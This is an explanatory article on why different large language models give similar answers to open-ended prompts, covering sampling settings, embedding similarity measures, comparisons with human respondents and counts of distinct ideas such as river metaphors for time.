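# Homogenization of open-ended answers across large language models

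## Open-ended prompts and how language models answer them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a request, or prompt. Competing companies build them, yet the models give much the same answer to many open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt "Create a metaphor that relates to time" on Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen1.5-110B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Gemma-2-27B from Google. Llama described time as a river of moments, Qwen described it as a river that carries us along and never lets us turn back, and Gemma's answer began, "Time is a river, constantly flowing, carrying us along its current." Other wordings of the request also produced river metaphors from all three models.

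Jiang and colleagues picked these answers as illustrations, so the examples show that such matches happen but not how often. In another example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) and OpenAI's GPT-4o were asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but both came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes the match much less surprising.

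An open-ended prompt is a request that many different answers would satisfy, such as "write a metaphor about time" or "suggest a three-day plan for Osaka". "How many atoms are in 6.71 grams of sulfur?" is a closed prompt. The distinction is not always clear. When Jiang and colleagues asked three people how many reasonable answers a given prompt allowed, one sometimes said fewer than three while the other two said more than twenty.

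Everyone wants models to agree on the sulfur question, but someone who asks several models for an Osaka plan presumably hopes to see several plans. Too little variety is usually called homogenization, meaning a narrower spread of answers than a stated comparison group would give. The term means very little unless that group is named, whether it is people answering the same prompt, one model answering it repeatedly, or some other group.

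### Drawing words from a distribution

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

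P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The words a model samples early in an answer affect it more than the words it samples later. Once the model has sampled "river" after "Time is a", words like "flowing" and "current" become likely, so a single word can mostly determine the rest of the answer, including its main idea.

Temperature is one of two settings that change the token probabilities before the model samples a token. If the model gives token i a raw score u_i, then at temperature t the token's probability is exp(u_i / t) divided by the sum of exp(u_j / t) over all tokens j. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, shifting probability toward tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 flattens it, shifting probability toward unlikely tokens. As t approaches 0, the probability of choosing the top token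 approaches 1.

Top-p cuts off the unlikely end. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, throws out the rest and rescales what remains to 100%. Here is how both settings act on an invented four-word vocabulary for the word after "Time is a":

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
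| river | 83% | 60% | 43% | 63% |
| thief | 14% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| weaver | 2% | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| sandwich | 1% | 5% | 12% | 0% |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They worked with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from the same year. Searching for the most probable continuation gave bland text that repeated itself in loops. Sampling from the full distribution gave gibberish, which they blamed on the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up fairly often. One bad draw then makes the text that follows worse. They also cite earlier analyses in which lowering the temperature improved quality but reduced diversity. Raising the temperature can therefore add variety, but at some point the text stops making sense.

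Because of the random draw, the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, though it can also repeat an answer. In the invented example, two separate draws give the same word about 44% of the time at temperature 1, 71% at temperature 0.5 and 30% at temperature 2. These figures would be the same if the two draws came from different companies' models that happened to have the same probabilities. Two models can therefore agree often without any contact with each other if their distributions are similar and give one word a high probability.

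For their main measurements, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Users increasingly can't choose such values, even when they call a model from their own software. Anthropic's checklist for moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 tells developers to set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5 mini supports only a temperature of 1. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores. With models like these, anyone who wants more variety has to change the prompt or use another model.

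### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* (2025) describes GPT-4o as the product of billions of internet texts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

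Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reply to requests by imitating example answers. In preference optimization, which comes next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring method grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more probable. The grader is often a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

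Rival developers may use the same materials at each of these stages. They all have access to much of the public web. They may take example answers from another company's model, and they can also use the same preference data and reward models. Sometimes they start from the same base model. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, built its Tulu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. Most companies disclose little about their training, and Jiang and colleagues could only suggest shared data and model-written training text as possible explanations for the similarity they found.

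### Putting a number on similarity

Tens of thousands of metaphors are too many for people to compare pair by pair, so researchers mostly compare their embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Researchers get embeddings from a separate model that has been trained to give similar embeddings to texts with related meanings.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that "time is a river" has the embedding (3, 4), "time is a stream" has (4, 3), and a soup recipe has (4, −3). Cosine similarity multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the length of each of the two arrows they describe. All three arrows have length 5.

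- River and stream: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- River and soup: (3×4 + 4×(−3)) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0

A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts are unrelated. Some papers, such as *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. By that measure, river and stream are 0.04 apart, and river and soup are 1 apart. Other papers multiply the similarity by 100. The same result can therefore appear as a similarity of 0.80, a similarity of 80 or a distance of 0.20.

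Jiang and colleagues print several pairs of answers with their similarity scores. Two short essays on global warming that differ by a few words at the end score 0.996, as they should. Among the metaphors for time, a pair that both use a river scores 0.689, while a pair that uses a river and a tapestry scores 0.663. A reader would probably say that only the first of these pairs shares an idea, yet their scores are almost the same.

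Two summaries of the Nissan R390, a racing car, score 0.855 even though they contradict each other on basic facts. One describes a car with a six-cylinder engine that competed in Group B rallies, and the other describes a car with a V8 that competed at Le Mans.

A high cosine similarity between two answers mostly means that they cover the same subject in a similar style. It doesn't show whether they share an idea or whether either is correct. Answers to the same prompt would share a subject even without homogenization, because the prompt supplies it. The score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the similarity expected without the effect being tested.

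### One model repeating itself, and different models agreeing

Within-model and cross-model similarity are easy to confuse. Within-model similarity, which papers often call "intra-model", is how alike one model's answers are when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. Cross-model similarity, or "inter-model", is how alike different models' answers to the same prompt are.

Suppose that, in ten tries each, model A always gives "river" as a metaphor for time and model B always gives "thief". Within-model similarity is as high as it can be for both, and cross-model similarity is low. After one answer from A, a user would get a new idea by asking B but not by asking A again. If B also gave "river" every time, both kinds of similarity would be high and the second model would add nothing. If A and B each spread their answers evenly over the same ten metaphors, both kinds of similarity would be low,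 and twenty answers from A alone would give about as much variety as ten from each.

Real models fall between these cases. Over the 100 prompts that Jiang and colleagues used, answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash were much more similar to one another (0.89 on average) than to answers from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (0.73).

Averaged over many independent answers, the similarity between two models can exceed one model's within-model similarity, but not both. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the cross-model average is the dot product of the two models' mean embeddings. This can't exceed the squared length of the longer mean, which is the higher of the two within-model figures. A cross-model figure close to the within-model figures therefore means that switching models changes little, at least as measured by the embeddings.

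### Earlier work on monoculture

Concern about everyone relying on one system predates chatbots. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next candidate on the same list, which has the same errors. A separate ranking would have given an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, at some accuracy levels each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two together would have hired better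 people with their own evaluators.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover similar systems that share parts, which is closer to the situation with language models. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If two systems each fail 20% of people, they would both fail the same 4% of people by chance; if the actual overlap is 10%, the ratio is 2.5. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio in their tests. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it.

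Researchers still dispute how much harm monoculture does. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market. All of this work concerns decisions about people or cases, which differ from open-ended outputs such as metaphors or travel plans.

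*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early and much-cited experiment on open-ended writing, in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories from the group with up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than the unaided ones. But the stories in both groups with AI ideas were more alike. With access to one idea, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher than among unaided writers, on a 100-point scale. That difference is about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided writers.

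Every AI idea in that experiment came from GPT-4, which got one fixed prompt per story topic. GPT-4 may have only a limited range of ideas for sea adventures, and writers who each used a different model might have ended up with different stories. Or the other models may have much the same range of ideas. Wenger and Kenett pointed out that researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by studying a single model and would have to compare models with one another.

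## Models compared with people answering the same prompts

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) traces the comparison of time to a river back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that repeatedly produce this metaphor may have collapsed onto a single answer, or they may have learned quite accurately how people write.

Comparing models only with each other can't show whether their answers are narrower than those of the people they assist or replace, which is the usual worry about homogenization. If eight in ten people also answered "river" when asked for a metaphor, a model that did the same would do little to narrow the range of metaphors in circulation. Heavy use of that model could narrow the range a lot if only one in ten people gave that answer. Measuring this requires giving people the same prompts, which Jiang and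 colleagues didn't do.

### Three creativity tests

In a January 2025 preprint, Wenger and Kenett compared 22 models with 102 people by giving them the same three psychological tests. The people were recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In each test, the respondent writes a list of words or short phrases. They preferred lists to stories because models may share habits of grammar and phrasing, which could make long texts look alike even when their ideas differ.

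- Alternative uses: respondents list up to ten uses for a common object (a book, a fork, a table, a hammer or a pair of pants). Examples for a book in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* include a doorstop, a fly swatter and kindling.
- Forward flow: respondents start from a given word, such as "candle" or "snow", write the next word that comes to mind, then the next word after that, and so on for about 20 words. Duke's example runs fire, candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee, stripes, zebra.
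- Unrelated words (formally the Divergent Association Task): respondents name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. "Volcano, spoon, jealousy" would be a decent start.

For the main comparison, the researchers used seven 2024 models, one per developer: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Cohere's Command R Plus, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large and Microsoft's Phi-3 medium. They joined each respondent's whole list into one text, removed punctuation and filler words, embedded the text and measured the cosine distance between every pair of respondents. Seven models make 21 pairs per prompt, and 102 people make 5,151. A larger group doesn't raise the average distance between pairs, so the unequal numbers don't make people's answers look more varied, but having only seven models makes their average less precise.

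| Test | Mean distance between models | Mean distance between people | Models closer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 38% |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 36% |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 19% |

These gaps range from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 large. The p-values, which go down to about 10⁻⁸⁰, deserve less attention because the statistical test treats every pair as a separate observation. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects all six.

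Individually, the models' lists were about as original as the people's. Wenger and Kenett scored originality by how far a respondent's words were from the prompt or from each other. Models scored slightly higher than people on alternative uses (0.711 against 0.696) and higher by a wider margin on unrelated words (0.801 against 0.753), while people scored higher on forward flow (0.637 against 0.603). *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a much larger study of the unrelated-words task, with 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, in which people scored slightly higher on average.

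Answers can score high on originality and still be homogenized. Ten words that are far apart in meaning score well even if every other model lists the same ten. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists of unrelated words. A user who sees only one of these lists can't notice the repetition.

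### Instructions, length and phrasing

On the alternative uses task, Wenger and Kenett asked people for "creative uses" but asked models only for "uses", which could by itself have made the models' lists more conventional. In a separate run, they told the models to be as original as possible, and the models' mean distance rose to 0.576. That is still well below the 0.738 for people, which suggests that the difference in instructions explains only part of the gap.

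Answer length also complicated the comparison. Wenger and Kenett first prompted the models for "short sentences or phrases" and gave three examples, and the models wrote longer answers than people did. Those answers had a mean distance of 0.427. The researchers then reworded the prompt until the models gave about the same proportion of one-word answers as people, but this raised the mean distance only to 0.459.

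Wenger and Kenett also tried a stricter control, removing every use longer than one word from both the human and model answers. The models' answers were still closer together, with a distance of 0.708 compared with 0.850 for people, but the gap fell by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142. They conclude that the substance of the answers drives the result and that structure matters little. The smaller gap means structure may matter more than they conclude, but it's hard to say how much more. The filter also discards every idea that takes two words to express, and it shortens the texts, which can change embedding distances for both groups.

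*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more general objection to these comparisons. Embeddings may place people's answers too far apart when they phrase the same idea differently, and a model's answers too close together when it phrases different ideas in the same way. Both errors exaggerate the gap between people and models. The objection is fair for alternative uses but much weaker for forward flow and unrelated words, where respondents write single words and have almost no phrasing to vary. Models were also closer together than people on those two tests.

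The same paper reports product-idea studies that used matched instructions and measured diversity by meaning. In two of them, model ideas were more diverse than human ones once the model took on different personas and reasoned step by step before answering. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found the opposite for metaphors. The researchers gave models personas with the same backgrounds as the human writers, but every pool of simulated metaphors was less diverse than every human pool. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the pool that people wrote without AI. Raising the temperature narrowed the gap but made the text less fluent.

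Both results could well be right, since the product idea and metaphor studies used different tasks and prompts. Together they make it unlikely that a single number describes how much narrower models are than people. Wenger and Kenett's models are now two years old, but the much newer model in the metaphor study still fell short of the human writers.

### One family of models against several

Wenger and Kenett found that five Llama models from Meta were not significantly more alike than the seven unrelated models. If shared ancestry caused the similarity, models from one company should be more alike than models from different companies. The comparison used ten objects in the alternative uses test instead of five, and the mean distance was 0.441 among the Llamas and 0.445 among the unrelated models.

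The test did not detect a difference between the Llama models and the unrelated models, but this is weak evidence that consulting two Llamas gives as much variety as consulting a Llama and GPT-4o. Five models make only ten pairs per object, and the reported power of the test was 0.01, so it had almost no chance of detecting a difference this small. Most of the Llama distances were lower than those of the unrelated models, but a few high values raised the average.

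*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), the journal version of the study, kept the main conclusion that models resemble one another far more than people do. The emphasis on model families seems to have changed, as *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models from the same company were even more alike than models in general. The safer reading is that a shared developer may add some similarity, but models from different developers are already much more alike than people are.

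### Ordinary prompts in thirteen languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) used more ordinary prompts than requests for ten unrelated nouns. The prompts came from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages written by about 13,500 volunteers. The study took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, 390 in all, each with about three replies by different volunteers.

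They put the same prompts to 23 open-weight models, meaning models whose files anyone can download and run. These came from five families (Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Aya Expanse) and ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at the same temperature and top-p that Jiang and colleagues had used. The results are cosine similarities this time, not distances:

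| Two answers to the same prompt | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, which gives a gap of 0.093 (95% confidence interval 0.078 to 0.108). Comparing one model with several people gives a gap more than twice as large, 0.200, but it mixes the difference between models and people with the difference between one respondent and several. These can't be separated because nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times and get independent answers. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people hear from many other people but tend to consult one model. That is a reasonable argument about society, but it is less useful to someone who already consults several models.

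Going from one model to two lowers the similarity between answers by 0.107, slightly more than half of the gap between one model and people. Answers from different models were less alike than repeated answers from one model on all 390 prompts.

Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than people's were. The other eight pairs all included Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, the two smallest models, whose answers outside English were often incoherent. Incoherent answers resemble few others, so they count as diverse by this measure.

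Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike, and the difference was statistically significant. The same-model gap was also smallest in Basque (0.076), and it was largest in Russian (0.270). Davey and colleagues examined whether this gap depended on how well each model handles each language, which they measured by its translations from English. The better a model translated into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled each other relative to the human answers. This was still true when they excluded cases in which models often replied in the wrong language, so those failures don't explain the whole pattern.

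However, Basque is the only language in the set with few training resources. Volunteers also wrote the prompts separately in each language, so the thirty Basque prompts may have allowed less variety in people's answers.

### What the multilingual comparison leaves uncontrolled

The models wrote 2,337 characters on average and the volunteers 585. Long answers can look alike because each covers most of the obvious points about a subject. To test whether this explained the gap in similarity between the models and the volunteers, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters. The gap barely changed, falling from 0.141 to 0.138 on a measure of shared character sequences and from 0.143 to 0.134 with a second embedding model.

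These checks covered only the comparison of one model with itself. The comparison between different models and different people used only one embedding model and full-length answers. Truncating the answers is also a crude fix, because it shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so it mostly compared the openings of long answers with complete short ones. Asking the models to write about as much as the volunteers did would be a better control.

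Five of the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Davey and colleagues embedded that reasoning together with the answer. Reasoning text may follow a common pattern regardless of the answer, but this can't explain the whole result, because every pairing of two different families, including those without Qwen, scored at least 0.717.

Davey and colleagues describe all 390 prompts as open-ended, but their stated selection rule required only that each have three reviewed human replies. If some of the prompts were factual questions, agreement between models on them would be a good thing. They also didn't test closed models, such as GPT or Claude, which are the ones most people use.

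### Getting answers that people really wrote

People paid to write short texts may now submit AI-written ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for their re-examination of Jiang and colleagues' work, starting with a pilot on three prompts. They suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and left the data out of their results.

The share of survey participants suspected of using AI depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of Prolific participants who took the basic version of the survey, and 83.7% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical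 Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They flagged nobody in another Prolific group, whom they had asked not to use AI.

The flagged answers to a question about data handling were more alike than the rest, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. Some of this similarity may reflect people working together, because nearly all the flagged answers came from Mechanical Turk, where about 40% of participants had closely related internet addresses. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of the 46 people they had flagged chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153.

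AI answers in a human sample probably make people look more alike than they are, which would make the true gap between people and models wider than the measured one. The effect should be small at Prolific's rate of 8% AI answers, because fewer than 1% of pairs would consist of two AI answers, and the mixed pairs have no obvious reason to be unusually alike. At Mechanical Turk's rate, about 70% of pairs would consist of two AI answers, and the sample would be useless as a human baseline. The same reasoning applies to the multilingual study if any of its volunteers pasted in a chatbot's reply.

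As a precaution, Wenger and Kenett dropped 12 of their 114 recruits for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks. But speed may not be a good sign of AI use. The people Xu and Malkin flagged tended to take longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A better safeguard against participants using AI was a comparison with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common. If the Prolific participants had relied on AI, their lists should have been more alike than the older ones. They were slightly less alike on forward flow and unrelated words, and more alike only on alternative uses. Wenger and Kenett's figures for human variety therefore look sound on the first two tests and perhaps a little low on alternative uses, in which case they understate the gap between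 people and models on that test.

Screening can also introduce an error in the opposite direction. If researchers delete human answers for being too similar, the deletions partly produce any finding that people are more varied than models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 14 of the 44 named high similarity between workers as one of the signs. Wenger and Kenett's filters didn't use similarity, so their study avoids this error. But Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human free-text answers from AI-assisted ones, and future researchers may be tempted to filter by similarity.

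### Stock answers, and which people to compare with

People also give similar answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of completing "as busy as a ___", where most English speakers would presumably write "bee". When Xu and Malkin asked their dinner question, about 40% of the participants they hadn't flagged named someone close to them, such as a grandmother or a friend.

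A comparison with people takes such habits into account, because they also make people's answers more similar to each other. But an average distance doesn't show how the answers are distributed. Two groups can have the same average when one has a single very popular answer and many rare ones, and the other has several fairly popular answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest comparing the share of the most common answer among people with its share among models. Neither Wenger and Kenett nor Davey and colleagues report that figure, so it is still unclear whether people choose the river as often as models do.

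The controls also don't account for who the people were. Prolific participants and OpenAssistant volunteers differ in age, education, interests and how hard they tried. Careless or mistaken answers lie far from the others, so they increase the measured variety even though few people would want them on a list of options. Originality scores don't correct for this, because they measure the distance between words, not whether an idea would work.

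The mean distance of 0.738 between Prolific participants listing uses for a fork or a hammer is a poor baseline for judging models that draft plans. Someone who asks several models for a plan would otherwise have asked a few people who know the subject. Three consultants have probably read many of the same books and learned the same procedures, so their plans might be much more alike than the answers of three random volunteers. The consultants might also differ on the most important points, which a crowd could miss entirely. A fair test would give experts and models the same planning task and compare the range and quality of their proposals.

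## Default answers and the rarer alternatives behind them

Two sets of answers can have the same average similarity but very different numbers of ideas. Ten metaphors for time might all use a river, but in such varied wording that each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.80. In a second set of ten, seven might use a river in nearly the same words and score 0.91 with each other. The other three use a thief, a sculptor and a candle, and every pair that includes one of them scores 0.70. The second set's 21 river pairs and 24 other pairs also average 0.80, even though the set contains four ideas instead of one.

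Schaeffer and colleagues separated default answers from rarer alternatives by sorting the answers by idea and looking at each idea's share. A group of models' default answer is the one it gives most often, and the ideas that each come up rarely form the tail of the distribution.

### Counting ideas

The effective number of ideas summarizes these shares in a single figure. It is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread as the actual, unequal shares. If p_i is the share of answers that use idea i, the Shannon entropy H is −Σ p_i ln(p_i), and the effective number is exp(H). For ten answers split 7, 1, 1, 1:

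- The common idea contributes −0.7 × ln(0.7) = 0.250.
- Each rare idea contributes −0.1 × ln(0.1) = 0.230, or 0.691 for all three.
- H is therefore 0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6.

The four ideas give about as much spread as 2.6 equally common ones. The formula gives K if the answers divide evenly among K ideas, and 1 if they all share one idea. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this measure to count the distinct factual claims in models' answers. They preferred it to entropy partly because a model that scores twice as high is effectively twice as diverse, which isn't true of entropy itself.

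Ecologists developed the measure to count species. It is one of the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types, as *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains. The simplest counts every idea equally and gives 4 for the split above. Another divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1.9 and mostly reflects the common idea. The version based on entropy falls in between.

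An effective number can't show the shape of a distribution. Two equally common ideas give 2.0, and three ideas split 8, 1, 1 give 1.9, although only the second case has a default answer, which makes up 80% of responses. It therefore helps to also report the default answer's share.

Sample size also matters because small samples can miss rare ideas. An idea that a model gives 1% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 answers. Wright and colleagues point out that comparing samples of equal size can therefore understate how much more varied one model is than another. They estimate how much of the full distribution each sample covers, mainly from the number of claims that appear only once, and cut the samples down to equal coverage before comparing them. In the 7, 1, 1, 1 example, three of the ten answers contain an idea seen only once, so the next answer has roughly a 30% chance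 of containing a new one.

### The river, the weaver and the rest

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same prompt for a metaphor about time and plotted 50 answers from each model in two dimensions. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by labelling what each answer compared time to. They collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also obtained 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues, written by 43 open-weight models. Claude Fable 5, which wrote none of the answers, did nearly all of the labelling from the text alone.

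| Answers | Number | Share with a river | Share with weaving | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newer models, all answers | 750 | 80.5% | 13.6% | 6.23 |
| 15 newer models, single-metaphor answers | 617 | 85.1% | 3.9% | 1.86 |
| 43 models from the original study | 2,150 | 90.2% | 3.3% | 7.11 |
| The same 43 without QwQ-32B-Preview | 2,100 | not reported | 1.5% | 2.05 |

The effective numbers vary so much because some answers contained several metaphors. Among the newer models, 132 answers offered a list to choose from, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted every comparison in each list. All of these lists came from five of the 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a list in 86% of its answers, while the OpenAI models never gave one. In the original data, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview replied with long brainstorms. It wrote about 2% of the answers but 37% of the comparisons, and removing it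 lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

The figure of 1.86 is therefore more useful for someone who wants one metaphor. The tail is fairly light when answers that list several metaphors are excluded, although Schaeffer and colleagues describe the distribution as one dominant idea with a heavy tail. Thieves, weavers, sculptors and seven rarer comparisons make up the remaining 15% of answers. Of the 37 comparisons in the newer data, 26 never appeared as the only metaphor in an answer.

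The original plot suggested two ideas because it left out most of the differences between the answers. Jiang and colleagues made it with principal component analysis, showing only the two perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the answers they shared, two directions captured only 18–19% of the variation, so metaphors about a thief, a painter and a mirror could all appear close to one about a weaver. Thieves were more common than weaving in those answers, at 4.5% against 3.3%. The shared answers came from 43 models, not the 25 in the plot, so weavers may have been more common in the plotted answers. Even so, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the split between rivers and weavers may oversimplify.

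Schaeffer and colleagues also ran three clustering algorithms on the embeddings, but the results are less convincing than the labels. On the 43 models' answers, the algorithms found 4, 5 and 42 clusters at their main settings, though some coarser settings returned two. The labels have weaknesses too, since people labelled only 15 answers and an AI model labelled the rest. A separate AI reader relabelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels, and it agreed with them on whether a river was present for all 100 of the newer answers and 98 of the others. The exact effective number also depends on choices such as whether a tide counts as a river, but the river leads regardless of those choices because no other comparison comes close.

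Both sides therefore accept that the answers are strongly concentrated. The correction makes the default look stronger, because it leaves one leading idea and no real second. It also shows that alternatives already exist in the models' answers, so a different prompt might bring them out more often. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether every model has the same alternatives.

Metaphors about time are also unusually concentrated on a single idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had the same 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics, and Claude Fable 5 labelled a sample of 100 answers per topic with one idea each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 42% for travel and 23% for nature. The average over all 12 topics was 39%. The figure for time is lower than the one given earlier because the labelling procedure was different.

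### One-word answers from 105 models

One-word answers can be compared directly, whereas sorting metaphors by idea takes judgement. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The 96 prompts in the October 2026 version cover subjects including cheeses, tools, philosophers and vices, and one asks only for a word. Parikh sent each prompt eight times to each of 105 models from more than twenty developers, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and collected 78,348 valid answers between July and early October 2026.

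The census compares words directly, after merging plurals and spelling variants, so Parikh didn't have to decide how high the cosine similarity between two answers must be for them to count as the same.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses, and the default answer's median share across categories was 58%. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. Some of the highest shares aren't very surprising, such as the Sahara's 99% for deserts, because few other deserts are as famous. Answers varied more for virtues, where honesty made up 23%, and for reptiles, where no answer exceeded 27%.

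When asked for any word at all, models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%), although this request should have produced the widest range of answers. The next most common word, "apple", came up 44 times, and there were 122 different words.

On average, the default made up 64% of answers from the 87 models made by major labs and other large developers, and 56% from the other 18, which were mostly small open models or models tuned to play characters. Less popular models therefore don't explain the concentration. The two groups had the same default in 82 categories.

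Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution. If the draws were independent and the distributions identical, all three assistants would name an oak about 86% of the time. In a category where each assistant gives the default answer 58% of the time, all three would give it only about 20% of the time, so how much a second or third model adds depends heavily on the question.

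### Scoring how unusual a model's answers are

The census also gives each model a score called surprisal, which is higher when the other models rarely give the same answers. For an answer a, the formula is:

surprisal(a) = −log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers, including any that only the scored model gave. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

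Suppose the other models gave 123 answers to "Name a cheese", naming four different cheeses, and the scored model added a fifth, halloumi. Then N is 123 and V is 5, so the denominator is 128.

| Answer | Times other models gave it | Fraction | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheddar | 95 | 96/128 | 0.42 bits |
| brie | 15 | 16/128 | 3.00 bits |
| gouda | 7 | 8/128 | 4.00 bits |
| feta | 6 | 7/128 | 4.19 bits |
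| halloumi | 0 | 1/128 | 7.00 bits |

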